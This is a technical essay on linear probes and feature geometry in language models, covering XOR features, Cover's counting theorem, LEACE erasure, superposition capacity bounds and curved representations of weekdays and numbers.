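The proof about truth and negation assumes that a and b are the only coordinates. A language model has thousands, and some of them might happen to encode products of features. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Samuel Marks (2024) set out to refute a similar suggestion by another researcher, Rohin Shah, but eventually conceded that Shah was right.

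The experiment used statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated. Half began with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:". Marks trained linear probes on activations from layer 14 of Llama-2-13B to detect whether a statement either began with "Alice:" or contained the word "not", but not both. This combination has no obvious use to a model, but the probes were perfect or nearly perfect on statements left out of training. Marks got the same result with other pairs of unrelated properties.

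If this holds generally, probes may fail on examples unlike their training data. Suppose someone trains a probe for *a* using only examples where *b* is absent. On those examples, *a* and "*a* XOR *b*" have the same value, so the probe could learn either one. When *b* is present, the two have opposite values.

How bad the news is depends on the strength of the XOR signal. Let a be +1 or −1, and let a second coordinate carry the XOR with strength r, so that it equals ra when b is absent and −ra when b is present. The training examples are then (1, r) and (−1, −r), and the weights with the widest margin are proportional to (1, r). On new examples with b present, the score is

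a × 1 + (−ra) × r = a(1 − r²).

At r = 1 the score is always zero and the probe is useless. At r = ½ the score is 0.75a, down from 1.25a in training, but it still has the right sign. The main reply to Marks was that basic properties produce larger differences in the activations than their combinations do, so ordinary probes mostly still work. Marks's data partly support this. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "Alice" and "not" appeared among the top three, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, although probes transferred less well from plain to negated statements.

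Another reply under the post suggested where the XORs come from. Suppose two properties share some attention heads, so that the model writes a slightly differently when b is also present. The activation is then

h = a v + b u + ab e,

where v and u are the vectors for the two properties and e is the small change when they occur together. The last term is the product from the truth table. If e does not lie in the plane of v and u, a probe can give v and u a reading of 1 and e a reading of −2, which yields a + b − 2ab. No part of the model has to compute the XOR on purpose.

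A randomly connected network can also produce products. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide feed-forward layer with random weights makes "and" linearly readable for every pair of properties, as long as only a few are present at once. But when Marks shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B, the XOR probe did no better than the 75 per cent that a flat boundary can reach without a product. Although the shuffled model may be far from meeting the theorem's conditions, the result suggests that the XORs in the real model depend partly on what it learned in training.

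*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) offers a reason why probes can still generalise. Newgas trained small networks with 1,000 neurons to compute "and" for every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Each neuron learned to read every input with one of two weights, a small positive one or a larger negative one. Any two inputs therefore divide the neurons into four classes, according to the weight each neuron gives to each input. Different weighted sums of the four classes produce "and", XOR or either input alone. In Newgas's worked example, the vector of weights for XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the vector for a single input. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it would favour the single input.

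The original finding may not be universal either. Someone repeated the test on another model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and got over 90 per cent accuracy on each property but no more than 75 per cent on the XOR. In Pythia-70m, a very small model, others found XOR accuracy above 75 per cent only in the last layer and only at one point in training. These are informal results from a comment thread. Most likely, larger models often make XORs of simple properties readable, but only weakly.

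### Four thousand dimensions fit almost anything

Marks's probes were trained on 2,400 statements, using activations with 5,120 coordinates each. With more coordinates than statements, a probe would have fitted the training data perfectly even if the labels were random, so only its accuracy on held-out statements is informative.

The reason is a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take N points in d dimensions. There are 2ᴺ ways to label them yes or no. The theorem counts how many of these labellings a flat boundary can reproduce, provided that the points are in general position, which rules out special alignments such as three points on one line in the plane. With D = d + 1, to allow for the threshold, the count is

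C(N, D) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D−1)],

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of n.

For four points in the plane, N = 4 and D = 3, so a line can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two are exclusive-or and its negation.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Each labelling that a flat boundary could already reproduce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating boundary can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so there are C(N, D−1) such cases, and

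C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1).

Repeating this step leads to the formula.

The number of labellings a flat boundary can reproduce grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Of the 1,024 ways to split ten points into two classes, it can reproduce 92 in two dimensions, 512 in four and all 1,024 in nine. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, every labelling of up to 4,097 examples is separable. At 8,194 examples exactly half of the labellings are, and at 9,000 almost none. A perfect fit to 9,000 varied examples would therefore be evidence that the labels are related to the activations, but a perfect fit to 1,000 would not, because a flat boundary could fit any labels given to them. Real activations are not quite in general position, and alignments among them can lower the count, but a few hundred examples are so far below the limit that this seldom makes a perfect fit informative.

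Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also asked what a perfect fit implies about a new example. A new point is ambiguous if one perfectly fitting boundary puts it on the yes side and another puts it on the no side. By the same argument as in the proof, the share of separable labellings that leave a new point ambiguous is C(N, D−1) / C(N, D). This share is 20/92, or about 22 per cent, for ten points in the plane, and 100 per cent when there are no more examples than dimensions. So with 2,400 statements in 5,120 dimensions, some perfectly fitting probes would answer yes for a new statement and others would answer no.

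Linear probes still work in practice because training does not choose among the perfect boundaries at random. Cover noted that the analysis leaves out two helpful facts: real examples cluster by category, and training methods tend to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between categories.

Curved boundaries make the counting problem worse. Cover showed that the theorem still holds if one adds products of coordinates as new inputs, as in the truth example, and includes them in the count. Adding every square and pairwise product of 4,096 coordinates gives about 8.4 million weights, so such a probe could fit any labelling of 8.4 million examples in general position. One check is to measure a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed for the dictionary form and the inflection of words and found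 that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks. Some of the networks' accuracy on dictionary forms seems to come from memorisation.

### When the averages coincide

A linear probe cannot learn the exclusive-or because true and false sentences have the same average representation. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the classes have equal averages. The result covers every convex loss, including squared error and the log loss of logistic regression. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses.

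One half of the proof starts by replacing each example's score with the average score for its class. This cannot increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. Since the probe is linear, the average score for a class is w · μ + b, where μ is the average activation of the class. If both classes have the same μ, every example now gets the same score, so the original probe did no better than a constant.

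For the converse, suppose the positive and negative examples have different averages, μ₁ and μ₀. The best constant guess under log loss has w = 0 and predicts p, the share of examples that are positive. At this starting point, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). This is not zero, so a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ reduces the loss.

"No better than a constant guess" applies to convex losses, and accuracy is not one. That is why the rule a + b > ½ could get three of the four sentences right when a constant guess gets two. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, a common measure of detectors, which is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. If the positive examples score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and the negative examples all score 0, both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.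 Someone who reports that a concept is linearly undetectable should therefore say which measure they used.

Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to erase concepts. Their method, LEACE, makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, as measured by mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept it comes down to

r(h) = h − [f · (h − μ) / (f · d)] d,

where μ is now the overall average, d is the difference of means and f = Σ⁻¹d. In the earlier terms, LEACE measures the concept with the filter and removes it along the pattern. In the complaint example, d is (3, 1) and f is (2, −2). The ordinary message at (0, 0) and the complaint at (3, 1), which are equally formal, both move to (1.5, 0.5). A step of formality still adds (1, 1), just as before. Simply deleting the component along (3, 1) would change each step of formality to (−0.2, 0.6).

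Applying LEACE to short biographies processed by BERT, an older language model, left logistic regression no better than chance at predicting gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Belrose and colleagues also erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model therefore evidently relies on grammatical information that can be read linearly.

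Even when the averages are equal, a nonlinear probe can still separate the classes. In the truth example the averages already coincide, so LEACE would change nothing, and a probe that multiplies a by b would still classify every sentence correctly. A linear probe can also succeed if it looks at only part of the data. Among the sentences without negation, the false one is at (1, 0) and the true one is at (0, 0), so a flat boundary separates them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes equal averages overall from equal averages within each group that matters for the task.

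In an experiment on a real model, Marks subtracted the average representation of the negated statements from that of each negated statement, and the average of the other statements from each of those, so that a linear probe could no longer detect negation. Linear probes could still detect both "Alice" and "Alice XOR not". A statement contains "not" when exactly one of these two readings is positive, so a nonlinear probe could combine them to recover the erased property.

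Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose, because in the worst case the activations could hold a concept in encrypted form.

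## How many concepts can one layer keep linearly readable?

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, traces this idea to Elhage and colleagues, who proposed it in 2022 to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. When a probe reads one concept, every overlapping concept present adds some interference, as formality did in the complaint example from the first section.

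Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. A layer may store many concepts, but only a few can be present in any one input. Let m be the number of concepts, k the largest number present at once, and d the number of dimensions.

### Storing a concept without being able to read it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors,

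h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the amount of concept i and aᵢ is the vector that writes it into the activation. Linear accessibility means that every concept also has a reading vector bᵢ for which bᵢ · h is within a small error ε of zᵢ.

A layer can store concepts linearly and lose no information about them, yet a linear probe may still fail to read one of them. Suppose a layer with one dimension stores two yes-or-no concepts as h = z₁ + 2z₂, where each z is 1 if its concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The four possible combinations give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so h always determines which concepts are present. In one dimension, a linear probe is a single threshold. A threshold of 1.5 detects the second concept, but no threshold detects the first, which is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2.

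### Adding up the interference

Applying a reading vector to the weighted sum gives

bᵢ · h = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other concepts j. If we scale bᵢ so that bᵢ · aᵢ = 1, the first term is the right answer and the sum is the interference. Suppose every amount lies between −1 and 1, at most k concepts are present, and no overlap bᵢ · aⱼ is larger than ε/k in either direction. The sum then has at most k nonzero terms of size at most ε/k, so the total error is at most ε.

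For concepts that are either absent (0) or present (1), a threshold of ½ correctly separates the two as long as the error stays below ½. Keeping every overlap below 0.125 is enough when four concepts are present, but the limit falls to 0.0625 when eight are.

Garg and colleagues get such small overlaps by choosing the vectors at random. Every entry is +1/√d or −1/√d, and each concept uses the same vector for writing and reading. The overlap between two of these vectors is the average of d random signs, which is typically about 1/√d in size. Halving the overlap therefore takes four times as many dimensions, which is why doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

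The chance that any pair among the m vectors overlaps by more than μ is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). Once d exceeds 4 ln(m)/μ², this chance is below 1, so a set with no such overlap must exist. For a million concepts and μ = 0.125, that takes about 3,540 dimensions, which would fit in Llama-3.1-8B. Allowing eight concepts at once takes about 14,150 dimensions, more than the model has. The requirement grows more slowly with the number of concepts stored, and going from a million to a trillion only doubles it.

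In general, Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading needs at least on the order of

(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

dimensions, and that on the order of k² log m are enough. So the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of k, up to logarithmic factors. Nonlinear decoding needs only on the order of k log(m/k). That result comes from compressed sensing, a field that recovers sparse signals from a small number of measurements. One of its methods, basis pursuit, considers every set of amounts that could have produced the activation and picks the one with the smallest total size, |z₁| + … + |zₘ|. With suitable writing vectors, this recovers every combination of up to k concepts exactly. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they describe how the requirement grows and can't tell us the capacity of a particular model.

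Whether a layer looks readable also depends on how the readings are scored. In the example with a million concepts, four of them present at a time, applying thresholds to linear readings from a 4,096-dimensional layer would identify the concepts without mistakes. But a bound on squared error in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that, if the concepts are uncorrelated and equally common, linear readings can explain on average only about d/m of their variance (the number of dimensions divided by the number of concepts), or 0.4 per cent. Each concept is present in only about four inputs in a million, so its variance is tiny, and the faint interference on all the other inputs adds up to much more. A researcher who reported only the variance explained might conclude that the layer had no linearly readable concepts.

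### Why a better arrangement doesn't help much

About k² dimensions are enough with random vectors, but a different choice of vectors might need fewer. Proving that too many vectors in too few dimensions must overlap would not rule this out, because two writing vectors can overlap heavily without any interference if the reading vectors are chosen to compensate.

Garg and colleagues instead study the m-by-m table whose entry in row i and column j is bᵢ · aⱼ. Accurate reading requires diagonal entries close to 1. Because every entry is a product of two d-dimensional vectors, the table has rank at most d, so all its rows are combinations of at most d of them. Noga Alon proved that a table with large diagonal entries and very small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, some entry off the diagonal must be larger than ε/k. The same holds for any large enough part of the table,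 so every group of m/(4k + 1) concepts contains a pair that interferes.

One interfering pair isn't enough to cause a failure, so the proof has to find many that affect the same reading. It treats the concepts as points in a graph and joins each pair that interferes. By Turán's theorem, if every group of that size contains a joined pair, the graph must have many joined pairs. There are enough that one reading vector has overlaps larger than ε/k in magnitude with at least 2k other concepts. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that contains exactly k of the concepts with same-sign overlaps produces an error of more than k × ε/k = ε.

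Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe does not change this growth rate, as long as the function is increasing. Such a function preserves the order of the scores, so the probe still accepts the half-space where bᵢ · h is above some threshold. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for these probes when the concepts are yes-or-no.

An activation function can still improve estimates of how much of a concept is present. Shi and colleagues consider two rare, independent concepts stored in one dimension as h = z₁ − z₂. An activation function that replaces negative values of h with zero gives the correct z₁ unless both concepts are present. The best linear estimate of z₁ explains only half its variance, however rare the concepts are. But for deciding whether the first concept is present, thresholding h at ½ gives the same answers as using the activation function. A two-layer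 probe could do more, and Garg and colleagues leave its capacity as an open question.

### Writing a concept and reading it

In the complaint example, the writing vectors are (3, 1) for complaints and (1, 1) for formality. The matching reading vectors are (½, −½) for complaints and (−½, 1½) for formality. Each reading vector has a dot product of 1 with its own concept's writing vector and 0 with the other, although the two writing vectors are only about 27 degrees apart.

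Garg and colleagues show how far apart reading and writing can get. Take a set of nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ, p and q, and let

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p and bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q.

If we treat the original vectors as exactly perpendicular for simplicity, bᵢ · aⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so every probe is perfect. But a concept's reading and writing vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, while any two concepts' writing vectors have a similarity of 0.9.

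A perfect probe can be a poor steering vector. Adding aᵢ raises the reading for concept i by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. Adding the probe bᵢ raises the reading for concept i by 10, but also raises the reading for every other concept by 9.

This construction relies on long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all reading and writing vectors have length close to 1 and the error is small, each concept's two vectors must be nearly identical. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, provide some evidence about which case real models resemble. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and copied each one into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained linear probes to predict which activations would lead to the right answer, using 25 tasks and two models.

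The median cosine similarity between the probes' weights and the pattern, the direction in which the activations differed, was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights were also less stable. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe on five different selections of questions, the two least similar versions had a median similarity of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means. They therefore built their steering directions from averages.

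Steering with a probe's weights is nevertheless a standard method, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) lists it alongside the difference of means. I think the difference of means is the better default, provided the examples are balanced. Someone who has only a probe can multiply its weights by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, which reverses the earlier formula for turning a pattern into a filter. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, the resulting direction had a median similarity of 0.99 with the difference of means.

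### Real inputs are not the worst case

Garg and colleagues' theorem assumes that the activation is exactly a weighted sum and that at most k concepts are present. It also requires accurate readings for every combination of k concepts, including combinations that never occur in real text. The layer needs many more dimensions to meet this last requirement.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, relaxes it by fixing one combination and asking how often randomly chosen concept vectors allow accurate readings. Some overlaps are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and their sum typically grows with √k instead of k. On the order of k log m dimensions are then enough. Putting a million concepts, an error below ½ and no other noise into the two sets of formulas gives roughly these requirements:

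| Concepts present (k) | Dimensions that suffice for every combination | Dimensions that suffice for one given combination, with 99 per cent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,540 | 610 |
| 8 | 14,150 | 1,220 |
| 16 | 56,600 | 2,450 |

In 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee covers 4 concepts in the first case and 26 in the second. The second figure seems more relevant to ordinary use, but the first matters if an attacker is trying to fool a probe, since they can search for combinations whose interference adds up. Vompa also cautions that a real model's vectors may not be uniformly random and that the link to language models remains speculative.

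Real concepts are also correlated. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together. A layer could write both with the same vector of length 1/√2 and use that vector to read them. Each reading would then be 1, the correct value, with ½ coming from the concept itself and ½ from interference by the other. An overlap of ½ would break the worst-case guarantee, but it causes no error here because the two concepts always appear together.

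Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found this kind of helpful interference in networks trained on real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a Wikipedia dataset, and trained a small network to compress that list and reconstruct it. "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but in 81 per cent of the passages containing the word, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. In similar passages that did not mention the Beatles, a negative bias and an activation function suppressed the false signal.

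In a version with 800 dimensions, however, a linear decoder could explain at least half the variance of only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that level. These networks only record which words are present, and Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that the networks don't capture the full richness of a language model's representations. The results are therefore weak evidence about how many concepts a language model keeps linearly readable, but they do show that treating all interference as noise is too pessimistic for correlated concepts.

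The help disappears when one of two concepts that usually occur together appears without the other. In the made-up layer, a text about Christmas in July (an example from Vompa) would give a reading of only ½ for Christmas and a false reading of ½ for December.

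## Which concepts need more than one dimension?

The capacity formulas assume that each concept takes up a single direction. Some concepts take up more, and researchers have used the word "nonlinear" for arrangements that cause quite different problems for a probe:

- Several independent numbers. A city has a latitude and a longitude, and a model can give each its own direction.
- A curve inside a small subspace. The days of the week may lie on a circle. Linear probes can read the two coordinates of its plane, but the day depends on both together.
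- Items stacked in the same dimensions. A network can store several items along the same directions at different sizes, so that no linear subspace contains one item without the others.

### When two dimensions are really one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, wanted to tell a true two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features that someone has plotted together. They define a feature as a function that turns some set of inputs into a list of numbers. It is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split those numbers into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

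- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude are roughly like this, and linear probes can read both from language models, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) note in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.
- The parts are never active together. If each breed of dog had its own direction, a dog would activate only one of them.

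A two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can make its coordinates independent or make one of them zero most of the time. A circle meets both conditions. Its coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values of y, and this holds however the axes are rotated. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so neither coordinate can be zero most of the time.

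Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. One is the smallest amount of information that a carries about b under any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. If the seven weekdays were equally common and formed a perfect heptagon, such a band could hold at most two of them, or 29 per cent of the points.

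### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder is more likely to learn many vectors that each cover part of a circle than two vectors that span its plane, because those two would both have to be active almost all the time, which the training penalises. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting points.

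In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century are arranged in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. The larger Mistral 7B also has circles for weekdays and months. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) checked the order of the weekdays in the full residual stream. For every curve it studied, the shortest closed route through the average activations for the seven days visited them in calendar order.

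A model may have a circle in its activations without using it to answer questions. Engels and colleagues tested this with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, answering only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly.

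In the two larger models, the researchers edited the activation at the name of the starting day or month. They replaced its two coordinates on the circle with those of another day or month, and set the rest to its average over all the prompts. Only the coordinates on the circle then carried information about the date in that activation. In early layers, this edit shifted the model towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. When they moved Mistral's activation to points inside and outside the circle, the results suggested that the angle determines the day.

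Chris Olah's note for Anthropic proposed another test. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature rather than seven separate ones that happen to form a ring. Mistral's activations show this pattern, with "very early" on a weekday closer to the previous day and "very late" closer to the next.

Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few features they could interpret. There may be few to find, their clustering may have missed some, or most may need more than two dimensions.

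### What one direction loses on a circle

Circular representations, such as the one for days of the week, arguably don't contradict the linear representation hypothesis, because two linear measurements locate a point in the plane and so identify the day. Engels and colleagues accept this and, like Olah, distinguish linear representations from one-dimensional ones. But someone using only one probe or steering vector still loses information.

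If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, a day's projection onto a chosen direction is the cosine of the angle between the day and that direction.

| Day | Angle | Reading along Monday's direction | Reading along a direction 13 degrees from Monday's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.00 |
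| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | −0.78 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Monday's direction detects Monday perfectly with a threshold of 0.8, but it gives Tuesday and Sunday the same reading. Turning the direction by 13 degrees gives every day a different reading, but the readings put the days in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. The readings for Monday and Tuesday are also only 0.19 apart, whereas the two days are 0.87 apart on the circle, so a little noise could confuse them.

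A single linear threshold can pick out only consecutive days, so it can represent "weekend" but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". It can separate 44 of the 128 possible sets of days from the remaining days, which matches Cover's formula for seven points in a plane.

A fixed steering vector has a similar problem. The vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). If it meant "two days later", adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), would give Saturday. Instead it gives (−2.12, 1.41), which lies outside the circle and is closer in angle to Thursday than to any other day. Moving every day forward by two requires a rotation, which uses both coordinates. Even between a single pair of days, a straight path cuts through the inside of the circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that steering along straight paths made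 probability jump between non-adjacent days, while steering along the curve moved it through the days in order.

### Numbers and line lengths

Numbers seem to combine a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers between 0 and 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as

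h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, so they call this shape a generalised helix.

The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, with 36 degrees for each unit. Adding 7 and 8 means turning by 252 degrees and then by 288, for a total of 540. Subtracting a full turn leaves 180 degrees, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 15. A direction along the line gives only the rough size of a number. Evenness, however, needs only one direction, because with period 2 the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, while the sine is always 0.

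To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and inserted the activation for the first number of another sum, or an approximation of that activation. They measured how much this raised the other answer's score before conversion to a probability. The full activation raised it by 8.34, the nine-dimensional helix by 7.21, the nine directions of greatest variance by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. The helix did worse than the high-variance directions on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the activations probably contain other numerical structure.

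A linear probe can read a quantity almost perfectly even when the model's representation of it doesn't lie on a line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, places line breaks in fixed-width text. After the first layer, a linear probe explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the number of characters since the last break. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95 per cent of their variance. Changing the activation within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

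The extra dimensions have at least two uses. First, they help keep neighbouring counts distinct. Placing 150 counts along a straight line requires either some very long vectors or very small steps between neighbours, whereas a curve can keep neighbours apart with vectors of similar length. Second, they let the model compare the character count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors by their dot product, and if both values were stored along a straight line, this would be the count times the width. That product is 3,600 at the end of a 60-character line but already 4,000 after 50 characters of an 80-character line, so no threshold on it can detect the end of a line. On a unit circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two positions, which is largest when they match. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate one curve relative to the other so that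 the positions match slightly before the line is full.

The final decision about whether to break the line is close to linear again. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't, and this boundary predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

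### Why the curves form, and what they make readable

Karkada and colleagues trace the circle of months to the training text. How often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, so January and February co-occur about as often as June and July. They prove that in word-embedding models this symmetry produces the observed shapes, with months on a circle and historical years along an open curve. The structure survived when they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. They attribute this to a hidden variable, presumably the time of year, that governs the wider co-occurrence statistics. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain why some models place celestial objects on a sphere.

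*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests why representing a quantity along a curve might help a model. If an activation contains a quantity s only along a line, a linear readout can compute little besides multiples of s. If it contains both s and s², the points lie on a parabola, and a linear readout can compute any quadratic in s, including the 10s − s² that picked out replies neither rude nor servile. Each further power of s adds a dimension and lets the readout compute more functions.

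Curvature can therefore make some groups of values easier to separate with a linear probe. Modell and colleagues found that the weekday and month loops in Mistral also bend into a third dimension, which a two-dimensional plot does not show. If the points for the seven days spanned six dimensions, a flat boundary could separate any of the 128 possible sets of days from the rest, including "Monday, Wednesday or Friday". A single direction would still not give the order of the days around the week.

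*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, weekdays and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers usually call these shapes manifolds, a word the paper describes as "partly convention" and "partly hope". *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports that the shapes remain stable across model families and sizes.

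Most of this evidence concerns quantities whose values a researcher can list in advance. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their approach becomes difficult to apply to concepts without a known scale, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), another study of curved representations, covers only numerical settings. It is unclear how far these results apply to concepts such as honesty.

### Position stored as size

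In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a representation that no set of directions can separate into its parts. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector as they go, to repeat up to nine symbols from a set of 30. The smallest networks had only 48 or 64 numbers in that vector.

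These small networks gave a symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and recorded its position by the length of its vector:

h ≈ s₁e(x₁) + s₂e(x₂) + s₃e(x₃) + …,

where e(x) is the vector for symbol x and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ shrink with each position. (In the actual networks, the scale can differ between coordinates.) Decimal notation works in a similar way. Writing 3, 7 and 2 as 3.72 stores three digits in one dimension, but no threshold can detect a 7 in the second place, because 3.72 and 5.71 have one and 4.65, which lies between them, does not. One has to read the 3 and subtract it before the 7 becomes the largest part of what remains. The networks decode their sequences in the same order, removing each symbol after producing it. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

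They tested the idea by trying to replace one stored symbol with another. In networks that stored the sequence in 64 numbers, swapping the linear subspace for the symbol's position never worked, but adding the scaled difference between the new and old symbols' vectors worked 87 per cent of the time. Neither a linear probe nor a small nonlinear one could decode the whole sequence at once. In networks with 1,024 numbers, swapping linear subspaces worked nearly every time.

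Unlike the circles, this code breaks Olah's rule that a longer copy of a vector represents a stronger version of the same feature, because here a longer copy represents an earlier position. But the networks studied were not transformers, as today's language models are, and their task only required memorising a sequence in order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models might develop similar codes because they must compress so many features into a small residual stream, but did not test this.

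### Hierarchies

Some concepts need many directions but don't form an obvious curve. Hierarchies are an example, as when Osaka is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia, which is in Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate linear map for each level of such hierarchies in five domains. From these maps they derived a direction for each parent, such as "part of Asia", and assigned each item to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's activation.

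They tested the maps on branches of the hierarchy left out of training, using only facts the model could already recall. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found the right parent for 93 per cent of organisations, 89 per cent of people, 72 per cent of organisms, 68 per cent of locations and 52 per cent of research topics. The directions also affected the model's output. Subtracting the direction for India and adding the one for Japan made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan. Such edits succeeded 35 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the domain.

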